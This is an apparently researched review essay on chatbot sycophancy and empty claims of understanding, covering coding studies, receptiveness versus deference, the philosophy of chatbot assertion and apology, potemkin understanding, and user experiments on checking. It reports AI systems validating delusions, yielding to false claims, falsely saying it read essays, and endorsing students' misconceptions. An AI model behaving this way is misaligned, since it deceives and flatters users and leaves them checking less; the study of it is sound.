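| Sycophancy code | Share of chatbot messages | Sampled labels that people upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
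| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Reflective summary | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Says that others admire the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
| Dismisses counterevidence | 2.7% | None in the sample |

Moore and colleagues call reflective summaries the most common form of sycophancy, but these summaries rank third in their own figures. The reported rate is also doubtful, because people upheld only a third of the labels in a sample of nine. If the same proportion held for all the labels, the true share would be about 12%, but nine labels are too few to support a firm correction.

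A message could have several codes, and Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often rephrased an idea, exaggerated its importance and praised the user for it. They don't report how often a summary and praise occurred in the same message, but the totals set a minimum. They say in one place that more than 80% of chatbot messages contained some form of sycophancy. If the figure was 80%, the share with both a summary and praise was at least:

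65.0% + 36.3% − 80% = 21.3%

That would be more than half of the summaries. But if summaries and praise were unrelated, about 24% of messages would contain both by chance. Elsewhere, the paper gives the total as "more than 70%", and a total of 70% would raise the minimum to 31%. The published figures therefore aren't enough to tell whether summaries tended to come with praise.

The coding scheme defines praise to exclude neutral summaries and simple acknowledgment, and defines a reflective summary to exclude replies that add substantially to what the user said. One example of a summary begins "You've essentially outlined a system that" and then describes the user's scheme for storing magnetic energy. This reply shows that the chatbot has followed the idea, but the chatbot is at fault for describing the scheme as a system without asking whether it could work.

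A reflective summary is a paraphrase, so we can learn little from these figures about empty claims to understand. They suggest that better comprehension wouldn't eliminate sycophancy, because a chatbot can restate a delusion accurately and then encourage it. The figures also don't show that summaries contributed to the delusions. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary users, and they note that several of their codes also apply to harmless conversations.

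### Acknowledging a view without deferring to it

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue that measures of social sycophancy penalize a good way of disagreeing. Psychologists use "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. Isley and colleagues imagine a user who likes a poem that the model would judge to be bad. The model can say that it understands why the user likes the poem and then either point out its flaws or call it excellent. Only the second reply defers to the user.

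They tested this with the Reddit posts from ELEPHANT whose posters were judged to be in the wrong. They scored each reply for receptiveness and for social sycophancy, which they measured by adding up four signs: validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing, and a more positive tone than a comparison reply. Among replies that told the poster they were in the wrong, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64.

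GPT-5.6 Terra then rewrote the human comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict, which it managed in 97.9% of cases. The sycophancy scores still rose sharply, mainly because nearly every rewrite now counted as validating and more positive. This was partly a result of the design, because the rewriting instructions asked for a demonstration of listening and the test for validation counts phrases such as "I completely understand where you are coming from". Still, it illustrates the problem Isley and colleagues wanted to expose, that a reply can score higher for sycophancy while still telling the user that they were wrong.

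Their receptiveness score gives empty phrases less credit. GPT-5.6 Luna rated ten features of each reply from 0 to 4, and the researchers weighted these features using human ratings of 2,860 other texts. For acknowledging the other person's perspective, the instructions cap a generic "I understand" at 2. That feature has a weight of 0.130, so the generic phrase adds at most 0.26 to the total, half of the 0.52 that a reply can earn by engaging with the person's view throughout. The model doesn't check whether an acknowledgment, even a specific one, reflects real understanding.

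Isley and colleagues next asked 200 people to compare original replies with more receptive versions that reached the same verdict. Participants rated quality on a seven-point scale and used a scale from −2 to +2 to indicate which reply the author would be more likely to listen to.

| Original reply | Gain in quality from the rewrite | Preference on listening |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | +1.50 | +1.00 |
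| Written by a model | +0.13 | +0.24 |

The rewrites of human comments did just as well with participants who thought the author was in the wrong, so sympathy for the author doesn't explain the preference. But participants may have preferred the rewrites mainly because they removed insults. Reddit comments can be harsh (one of the least receptive in the collection tells a parent to grow up), and hostility has by far the largest weight in the receptiveness score, at −0.351. Models' replies were already fairly polite, and making them more receptive improved them only slightly. The participants were also judging advice to someone else, and people may react differently to criticism of themselves.

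#### Does a more understanding tone change the verdict?

To measure deference directly, Isley and colleagues gave models each dispute twice, once in the author's words and once as a neutral account about "Person A". They then compared how much fault the model assigned to the author:

deference score = share of disputes where the first-person reply is softer + half the share where both replies reach the same judgement

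A score of 0.5 means that speaking to the author gave no overall advantage, although equal shifts in both directions could also produce it. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. GPT-5.6 Terra was much more receptive than the other two, so a model can often acknowledge people's views without favouring them.

The two can still affect each other. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. At 0.56, softer verdicts for the author outnumber harsher ones by 12 percentage points. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead wrote their ordinary reply and then revised its wording, they became more receptive but their deference scores barely changed, ending at 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini.

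This is good evidence that acknowledging a view differs from giving in to it, at least in moral disputes. But it doesn't justify unearned acknowledgment, because a receptive speaker is supposed to have considered the other person's view, and a model can produce receptive wording without having done so.

### Is yielding to users a social response?

Even when a model does give in, it may be putting too much weight on a claim in the preceding text rather than trying to please anyone, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) suggest in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They took multiple-choice questions that models had answered correctly and added a statement in favour of a wrong answer. The statement came from the user, a stranger, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

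The four leading models in the study changed their answers in response to all of these sources. They followed a user more often than an unidentified third party, but credible sources influenced them far more than users did. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

Shapira and colleagues also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. If models were agreeing to win the user's approval, the claim should have had less effect when the user wouldn't see the answer. But the result can't rule out a social origin. A model could have learned to agree because raters rewarded it, and then kept agreeing regardless of who would read the answer.

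The same tendency can be useful, since a model should change a wrong answer when it receives reliable information. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rate rose to only 27% for Opus 5 and to 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 looked less sycophantic partly because it was less likely to change its answer, whoever made the suggestion.

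In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights that supported yielding to users and set them to zero. The models then yielded to users less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities were largely unchanged. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same.

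The researchers found no consistent evidence that yielding on facts shares a mechanism with excessive validation. This weakens the case for grouping "I understand how you feel" with "You're right, the answer is B" merely because both please the user. However, the researchers tracked answers rather than phrases, so their experiments can't show what produces an empty acknowledgment.

### "You're absolutely right!"

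In 2025, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it kept saying "You're absolutely right!" In one case, it said this after the user wrote only "Yes please".

Someone who says "Yes please" is accepting an offer, not making a claim, so there is nothing for them to be right about. Claude's reply expresses emphatic agreement, but here it just means "OK" or "Got it". A test for flattering language would count this as sycophancy, but a test for changed answers would not, because Claude had no answer to change. In the study of apologies described earlier, models did have an original claim, but they often repeated it after sounding as if they had conceded the point.

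Saying "I understand" is more troubling after a real disagreement. Ye and colleagues cite 2026 figures from Anthropic in which Claude's rate of sycophancy was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in those where the user didn't. Pushback may not have caused the whole difference, since people may argue most about topics where Claude already tends to give way.

If Claude says "You're absolutely right!" even in reply to "Yes please", a programmer who disputes its diagnosis of a bug learns very little from getting the same reply. Claude may have checked the code and found that the programmer was correct. It may have given in without checking, which would be sycophancy, or it may only be acknowledging the message.

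## Is a model that says "I understand" saying something false?

A model that says "I understand" is sometimes saying something false. The words keep their ordinary meaning when a language model produces them, so the sentence can be true or false even if the model isn't asserting anything. Whether it is true depends on what "understand" requires. The sentence is always false if understanding requires conscious experience and models have none. If understanding only requires correctly grasping what the user meant, the sentence is true in some conversations and false in others.

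Suppose Ruth asks an assistant, instead of Daniel, to move her ten o'clock meeting back an hour, and the assistant replies "I understand". There are at least four ways to read that reply.

| What "I understand" is | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| A report of a mental state the model lacks | Never |
| Words that assert nothing | Neither true nor false |
| Bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as a statement made without regard for truth | Possibly, but only by luck |
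| A prediction that the next output will fit what the user meant | Yes, if the output does fit |

### A report of a mental state

The argument that a model's "I understand" is always false has three steps. A person who says "I understand" reports a state of their own mind. The words mean the same when a model produces them. The model has no such state, so the sentence is false even if the assistant then books eleven o'clock, as Ruth wanted.

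In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) defend the second step and judge some similar sentences false. They discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word," but it had not retrieved any of them.

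But that claim was false simply because the text never reached ChatGPT, which we can establish without deciding whether ChatGPT has a mind. "I understand" is harder to judge. The best reply to the argument is that "understand" names a success, as Ryle thought, rather than reporting an inner state. A driver who feels sure of the directions and then takes the wrong road did not understand them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also separates success from experience. It credits current models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains, but denies that they have the body or the stable internal state that human-like understanding would need.

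This reply works less well when the phrase expresses sympathy. In *Chatbot apologies* (2025), Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz quote an exchange in which a user told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its answers had cost them $130. Copilot replied, "I understand how frustrating it can be to lose money". A person who said this would be conveying sympathy, which Magnus and colleagues hold that Copilot doesn't have. Copilot could still lack that sympathy even if it worked out exactly what the user wanted.

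### Words that assert nothing

Many philosophers hold that a sincere assertion requires a speaker who believes something and intends to communicate it. If chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions, they assert nothing. Some go further and conclude that the output has no meaning, which would leave nothing to be true or false. Stone and Stojnić present the problem as three claims that can't all be right:

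- Chatbot output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues reject the first claim and consider the meaning an illusion on the reader's part. Stone and Stojnić reject the second. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever reject the third because they consider ChatGPT a full linguistic agent.

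The argument starts from slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. The resulting sentence is about rats and is false, and it would lose the speaker a point in a quiz. So words carry their conventional meaning even when the speaker intended something else.

Stone and Stojnić argue that a speaker produces a word by selecting an entry from a mental vocabulary, and that this entry goes back through other speakers to the word's origin. A wave that happens to trace "Spain" in the sand selects no such entry, so it has not written a word. Language models acquire words from text that people wrote and select among them in a comparable way, so they produce real words with the usual meanings. Similarly, a chess program's moves count as chess although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

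"I understand" is a harder case for this argument than "Madrid is the capital of Spain" because its content depends on what "I" refers to and on the unstated object of "understand". Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language determine such things independently of the speaker's intentions. Their detailed examples are of "him" and "her", and a critic could accept those and still doubt that "I" refers to anything when no one is speaking. But Guinzburg had no trouble telling what ChatGPT's "I" referred to, or that its claim was false.

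Stone and Stojnić leave open whether a chatbot itself means what it outputs, so an assistant may assert nothing and still produce a false sentence. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle position on assertion and call chatbots "proto-assertors". *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) relays the question of why an airport announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same announcement. This question makes the dispute look less urgent, since passengers can learn their gate either way.

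### Why an apology asks for more

Magnus and colleagues think that apologies are a harder case for chatbots than assertions. Their argument has three parts.

Apologizing is something a speaker does by speaking, like an umpire making a call, and it requires a speaker with the right standing and attitudes about themselves. A chatbot produces "I'm sorry" because people have written it so often. That doesn't give it an attitude about itself, any more than hearing someone say "I am angry" makes you believe that you are angry.

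The philosopher Fintan Mallory suggests that people engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat chatbot output as assertion. Magnus and colleagues compare this to finding a star by looking up from Orion's belt, which doesn't require believing in a giant hunter. That pretence is useful because it leads to a fact about the world, where to find the star, whereas pretending that a chatbot is sorry leads only to more pretence about the chatbot.

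Finally, they make the moral argument that an apology repairs a relationship partly by committing the offender to change, so it requires someone who can recognize the injured person and keep a commitment. Chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user complains, even when the complaint is unjustified, and many retain no memory of the chat after it ends.

Memory tools weaken that last observation, but Magnus and colleagues reply that a chatbot's later improvement wouldn't show that its apology expressed a change of heart. A stronger reply to them builds on their concession that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, and that apologies which matched the gravity of a mistake would give users information about the world. They would still deny that the chatbot was truly apologizing.

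For "I understand", that concession matters more than the denial. Ruth doesn't need her calendar assistant to feel remorse. If it said "I understand" only when it had interpreted her request correctly, she would know whether to check the booking, whatever she thought about its mind.

### Bullshit

Calling "I understand" bullshit shifts attention from what the phrase means to why the model produced it. A reward model may give high scores to certain words whatever they mean in context. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." A sycophantic agent answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. It gives the correct answer in both cases, but says "Yes" even when the user is wrong. A model could similarly open with "I understand" whether or not it has understood.

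Magnus and colleagues find that Frankfurt's definition doesn't quite fit apologies, because an apology can be insincere but not inaccurate. They would have to widen it to cover indifference to whether any wrong took place. "I understand" fits the original definition better, since it is usually either true or false that the assistant has read the request correctly.

Researchers can test one form of the charge that models are indifferent to the truth by checking whether a model says "I understand" more often when that is true. ELIZA's stock "I see" clearly fails this test, while "Got it" from a careful listener, who rarely says it after misunderstanding, would pass. A defender of the models could object that indifference is an attitude, so a model without attitudes can't be indifferent, but the test doesn't depend on whether a model has attitudes.

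Even if the charge is fair, it doesn't make any particular "I understand" false. An assistant that says "I understand" to everyone is still right whenever it has understood.

### A prediction about the next output

If "I understand" predicts that the next output will fit what the user meant, Ruth can check the prediction by looking at her calendar. It was right at eleven o'clock and wrong at nine. Measuring the acknowledgment-behaviour gap applies much the same test to corrections.

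It is doubtful that the meaning of "I understand" includes a prediction about the model's future output. It does not if words keep their conventional meaning, as Stone and Stojnić argue. The prediction is better treated as something a user may infer from the sentence, and would be entitled to if the sentence were reliable.

An assistant can also misunderstand a request and still produce the right output. Suppose it takes "back" to mean earlier, finds that nine o'clock is taken, and books eleven as the nearest free slot. Ruth gets what she wanted, even though the assistant misread her. Conversely, a mathematician can fully understand a request for a proof and fail to find one. A fair test would therefore assess whether the output addresses the right request separately from whether it succeeds.

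One good output is also weak evidence of understanding, because when a person says they understand something, listeners expect them to be able to answer related questions too.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) found that this expectation often fails with models. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce a rhyme when asked to write in that scheme. When shown its own lines, it recognized that they didn't rhyme. The paper names this pattern after Potemkin villages, façades that create an illusion of substance.

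They argue that exams work, even though no exam can cover every use of a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku wrongly, so a few questions are enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every relevant string, such as a definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings such that any human interpretation that matches *f*\* on *S* matches it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding when:

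*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*

The researchers treated a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how the models did on the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
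|---|---|---|
| Judge whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it is or isn't an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers because the researchers rescaled it so that guessing would score 1.

In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether it was an example. With the same rescaling undone, they contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%.

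*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply. This is a serious problem for the keystone argument, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the tasks. They relied on their own judgement that someone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. The post's author still expects people would do better than the models.

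#### Results on newer models

The models in that study are now old, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) found similar failures in five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It tested them on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The models also had to write a program for the rule, judge examples, produce one, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

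The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. Some of that drop occurs because five tests give a model more chances to fail than one does. In a follow-up that avoids this problem, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 ten new versions of the tests for each of 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five. It failed at least one version on 15 of the 20 puzzles, and its average pass rate was 70%. Some decline was likely because the researchers had chosen puzzles it had already passed.

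They also report that when a model had written a correct program for a rule but gave a wrong answer elsewhere, the answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. A wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct rule, so this low figure is less striking than it sounds. It doesn't measure how often models misapply rules they have stated correctly. The models mostly ran on low reasoning settings and were not formally compared with people.

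*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found a wider gap in a weaker model. In tasks about competition between sellers, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but carried one out in only one of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, at 25.9%. The paper says the gap had closed, but its table still lists a gap of 14.8%, which suggests that correct descriptions and correct actions often came in different cases.

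### Absent understanding or uneven skill?

Researchers can describe the same pattern in opposite ways. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) examines models that explain how to compare decimals such as 9.9 and 9.11 but don't reliably get the comparison right. It credits these models with comprehension because they can explain the method, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues don't credit models with understanding a concept they explain correctly but misapply. The disagreement is partly about which ability "understanding" should refer to.

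A model may also fail a test of an ability it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a given occasion. Just as a child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the wording confused her, a model may fail because of the format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the others.

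*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a standard test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about its contents. GPT-3.5 could pass that version, but when a researcher made the bag transparent, it failed to recognize that the person would see the popcorn. Later work found that spelling out what such details implied removed many of these errors. Apparently, the model could reason about beliefs but had missed that people can see through a transparent bag.

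Most of these results are better described as uneven skill than as no grasp of the concepts. Models with no grasp would have judged examples correctly about half the time, and those in the potemkin study were right about 72% of the time. The failures still matter, because when GPT-4o rejects a third of its own examples, it may not consistently apply any single interpretation of the concept. A correct definition from it is then weaker evidence that it can apply the concept than one from a student who has done the exercises.

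These tests are about understanding concepts, but an assistant that says "I understand" usually claims to understand a request. GPT-4o evidently knew that the user wanted an ABAB rhyme. If it had opened with "I understand", that would have been true of the request, though it is doubtful that the model understood rhyme itself.

### Counting acknowledgments without settling the question

Shaikh and colleagues could count acknowledgments without taking a view on any of this, because they classified messages by what the words do in a conversation. An idea from the philosopher David Lewis, which Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) explain in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, helps to justify this method. Lewis compared conversation to a baseball game with a scoreboard, which records the moves so far and determines which moves are now allowed. A model that says "Got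 it" adds a claim of understanding to that record. Anyone can see the claim in the transcript without knowing whether the model understood.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton makes a broader case for this approach. Rival theories of meaning disagree about what lies behind language, but they all recognize that people take up, challenge, correct and repair what others say. Leighton argues that researchers can study how models take part in these exchanges without first choosing a theory.

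Judging whether a model's "I understand" is true requires evidence about what the user meant and what the model did next, which a count of such statements doesn't provide.

It also leaves out whether anyone is accountable for the claim. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms, which models do when they adjust to a correction, from owning a claim, which means treating it as a commitment one can be held to. If Daniel says "Got it" and books nine o'clock, Ruth can ask him to explain himself, and he has a reason to be more careful next time. An assistant that does the same can produce an apology, but a person or a company has to be responsible for the mistake.

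## How does apparent understanding affect what users trust and check?

People check an assistant's answer less when the assistant seems to have understood them, even if they don't say they trust it more. The best evidence comes from a 2026 experiment on clarifying questions. It bears only indirectly on phrases like "I understand" and "Got it", which no experiment appears to have tested on their own.

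### Clarifying questions and planted mistakes

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant to make everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Each person worked through three of six scenarios. A short brief stayed on screen during the chat and listed three requirements that the plan had to meet.

The assistant answered half the participants straight away, but before answering the other half, it asked two questions about preferences the brief left open. In one scenario, the brief required a smart lock to be installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

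Although the answers looked live, the researchers had prepared them in advance to control where mistakes appeared. Each person received three answers: one that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. For example, a faulty smart-lock answer would respect the user's wish to fit the lock themselves but give a delivery time of two weeks. Anyone could catch this mistake by comparing the answer with the brief.

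Zheng and colleagues chose broken requirements because people sometimes notice them. In a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources.

Participants then accepted each answer as it stood or marked the parts they wanted changed.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
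| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty answers | 39% | 52% |
| Mean time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who find a mistake may spend longer on an answer, but that can't explain the whole difference in review time. For correct answers alone, the average still fell from 75.5 to 53.3 seconds.

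The questions made people more willing to accept any answer, but apparently no worse at telling good answers from bad ones. People accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones, by 22 percentage points without questions and 24 points with them. Each group saw 180 faulty answers. The group without questions accepted about 70 of them, and the group with questions accepted about 94.

Part of the increase in acceptance was justified. The assistant followed people's stated preferences after asking questions, but followed randomly chosen ones when it asked none. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of answers to 11%. A better fit with people's preferences is a good reason to accept an answer, but it doesn't justify accepting one that delivers the lock a week late.

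#### Mistakes close to the question

Participants were most likely to miss a mistake when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the broken requirement belonged to one of those topics, and 43% when it belonged to the topic the assistant had not raised. The group that was asked no questions accepted 39%, so most of the extra acceptance came from topics the assistant had asked about. After being asked who would fit the lock, people may have felt that installation was settled, although nobody had discussed the deadline.

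Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Asking and answering a question may make a topic feel settled, much as grounding does between people. Or people may skim a paragraph because they can see that it follows their own choice, whereas the paragraph on the remaining topic followed a random preference. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every question led to a personalized answer. Adding a group that gave the same preferences on a form, without any conversation, would help to separate them.

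People sometimes kept a paragraph even after noticing a mistake in it. At the end, the researchers explained each planted mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the problem, and in 90% of those where they said they had only suspected one. These reports depend on memory, and some people may have claimed to notice a mistake they had missed.

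The decisions also had no real consequences, so people spending their own money might check more carefully. But most participants described themselves as careful. Of the 180, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI in everyday life.

### Less checking without more trust

Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference in general trust between the two groups on any of three questions. But when they asked people directly whether the clarifying questions had made them trust the final answer more, 81% agreed at least slightly.

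These results are compatible if the questions raised participants' confidence in a particular answer but not in the assistant as a whole. Their confidence in using an answer unchanged rose from 61.1 to 68.1 out of 100. A survey that asked only about trust in the assistant would not have detected the change in behaviour.

The position paper *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that when chatbots simulate understanding, they prompt social responses that "bypass critical evaluation". The experiment supports a weaker version of this claim, because people spent less time evaluating answers after the questions but still rejected faulty answers more often than correct ones.

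### Does the phrase itself matter?

A clarifying question followed by a suitable answer is evidence of understanding. For example, an assistant that asks who will fit a lock and then plans accordingly has understood that part of the request. "Got it" provides much less evidence, so users might reasonably give it less weight. But if people respond mainly to feeling understood, "Got it" could reduce checking in a similar way.

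An experiment could test whether "I understand" affects how well people check an answer by giving them the same faulty answer with and without the phrase at the start, then comparing how many caught the fault. No published study appears to have done this.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), the closest study to this question, varied a chatbot's manner and stance separately. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and it either adapted its stance to the user's or kept its own. Compliments had no significant effect on psychological reactance, the resistance people feel when something seems to limit their freedom. Adapting to the user's stance reduced reactance, and this reduction was associated with greater trust in the chatbot's competence.

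The result suggests that a chatbot's position may matter more than its friendly wording. But a compliment differs from a claim to understand. Also, if the results of *Is That Clear?* hold more widely, the trust users report is a poor guide to how much they check.

### Feeling understood and being understood

Users can feel well understood even when a system has misjudged them. For *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) built an emotional-support agent around Claude Opus 4.8, and 19 American adults used it for two weeks. In each of 1,093 sessions, a user described an event, and the system estimated how pleasant the user's feelings were, how aroused the user was and how much in control the user felt.

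Users rated the same three things on nine-point scales without seeing the estimates. They then talked with the agent and rated how well it had understood them, giving it an average of 5.45 out of 7.

| What the system estimated | Average error | Correlation with the user's own rating | Correlation between error and perceived understanding (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 1.20 points | 0.68 | −0.165 to 0.150 |
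| Sense of control | 1.30 points | 0.54 | −0.052 to 0.256 |
| Arousal | 1.65 points | 0.24 | −0.076 to 0.134 |

Larger errors in the estimates had little apparent effect on whether users felt understood. Negative correlations in the last column would mean that users felt better understood when the estimates were more accurate, but all three intervals include zero, and the interval for sense of control is mostly positive.

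Whether users felt understood may still have depended on what the agent did. They were judging the conversation, and an agent can underestimate how agitated someone is but correctly understand why they are upset. The first estimate also came before the conversation, and the agent could learn more during it. Finally, most ratings of understanding were fairly high, so they varied too little for a modest relationship to be easy to detect.

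Users did notice some errors. Eight described cases where the agent recognized the kind of feeling but misjudged its strength. One said it took their emotions "way too extreme". The agent worked only from text, even when people spoke, so it couldn't use their tone of voice.

Perceived understanding also depends on things that never appear in the conversation. For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked 109 employees of a large technology company to rate the empathy of chatbots they had used for their own tasks. The scale covered seven things, including whether the chatbot understood the user's feelings and point of view, and users particularly valued the latter. Conversations with a single poor reply were rated much lower overall.

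Suh and colleagues then had GPT-4o read 672 of the conversations and predict the users' ratings on a five-level scale. It was right 48.7% of the time, compared with about 46.7% for always answering "very good", the rating given to 314 of the conversations. The users' comments help explain why the ratings were hard to predict, since some users had expectations they never stated to the chatbot. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the ratings may not apply to current models.

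### Knowing that the reply came from an AI

People can feel heard by an AI, but less so when they know an AI wrote the reply. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of who wrote the reply from the effect of its label. They asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives, then gave each person a reply written by either Bing Chat or another participant. They labelled each reply as human or AI, sometimes falsely. In all, 456 people rated the replies they received.

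A statistics course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, repeats the analysis with the researchers' data. After setting aside the other factors in each case, AI authorship accounted for 4.7% of the variation in how heard people felt, and the label for 6.3%. Effects this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance (F = 22.0 and 30.3).

The published sums of squares, which measure the variation due to each factor, also allow a rough conversion into points on the seven-point scale. If the groups were about equal in size, the effect of the label on feeling heard was:

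√(4 × 55.8 / 455) ≈ 0.70

The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

| | Feeling heard | Rated accuracy of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat wrote the reply | +0.60 | +0.70 |
| The label said that an AI wrote it | −0.70 | −0.34 |

The two effects on feeling heard nearly cancel out when an AI reply is honestly labeled. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* similarly reports that people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate.

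The label reduced the feeling of being heard about twice as much as it reduced the reply's rated accuracy. Because the researchers assigned labels at random, this shows that people's sense of being understood depends partly on who they think is listening. The human writers were strangers recruited online, so the results don't show how Bing Chat would compare with a friend or counsellor.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same penalty for the AI label in a larger set of nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants found them more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as written by a person. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized caring about the person and sharing their feelings. People may therefore object less when an AI claims to understand them than when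 it claims to feel for them.

Interviews in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) support this reading. Almost all of the 21 users regarded a chatbot's empathy as simulated, and most thought that it couldn't share their emotions or care about them. They still inferred understanding when a chatbot went beyond repeating their words, remembered details or asked an insightful follow-up question. These users were looking for demonstrations of understanding in Sacks's sense, though they also took an acknowledgment of their emotions as a sign that the chatbot had recognized them.

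People may value AI replies but still prefer to hear from a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose between a human and an AI source and were always told truthfully which was which. Participants preferred human replies but rated AI replies as better at making them feel heard. However, they rated only the replies they had chosen, so people who picked AI more often contributed more of the AI ratings.

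### Do users notice?

Users can't discount unearned agreement if they don't recognize it. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied this in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) with 24 students who were new to machine learning. Each student had to improve two programs that trained simple models, using a different chatbot for each. The researchers had planted four errors in each program.

When a student expressed a misconception, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed it and the other corrected it, both in an encouraging manner. The paper illustrates the two responses with "Absolutely, your insight is well-founded" and "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". Because both chatbots were friendly, the friendly opening can't explain any difference in results.

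Students asked the two chatbots similar numbers of questions that contained misconceptions, and relied on them about equally often. But with the sycophantic chatbot they spent more of their time following unhelpful advice, and their programs performed significantly worse. Their mistaken beliefs about the task improved significantly only with the corrective chatbot.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any difference.

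| What students noticed | Students |
|---|---|
| A difference related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness | 7 |
| Some other difference, such as formatting or tone | 5 |
| No difference | 12 |

The paper's figure of 71% for students who failed to notice the sycophancy combines the last two rows. The researchers hadn't told students to expect a difference. Each session was also short, so the pattern might be easier to see with longer use.

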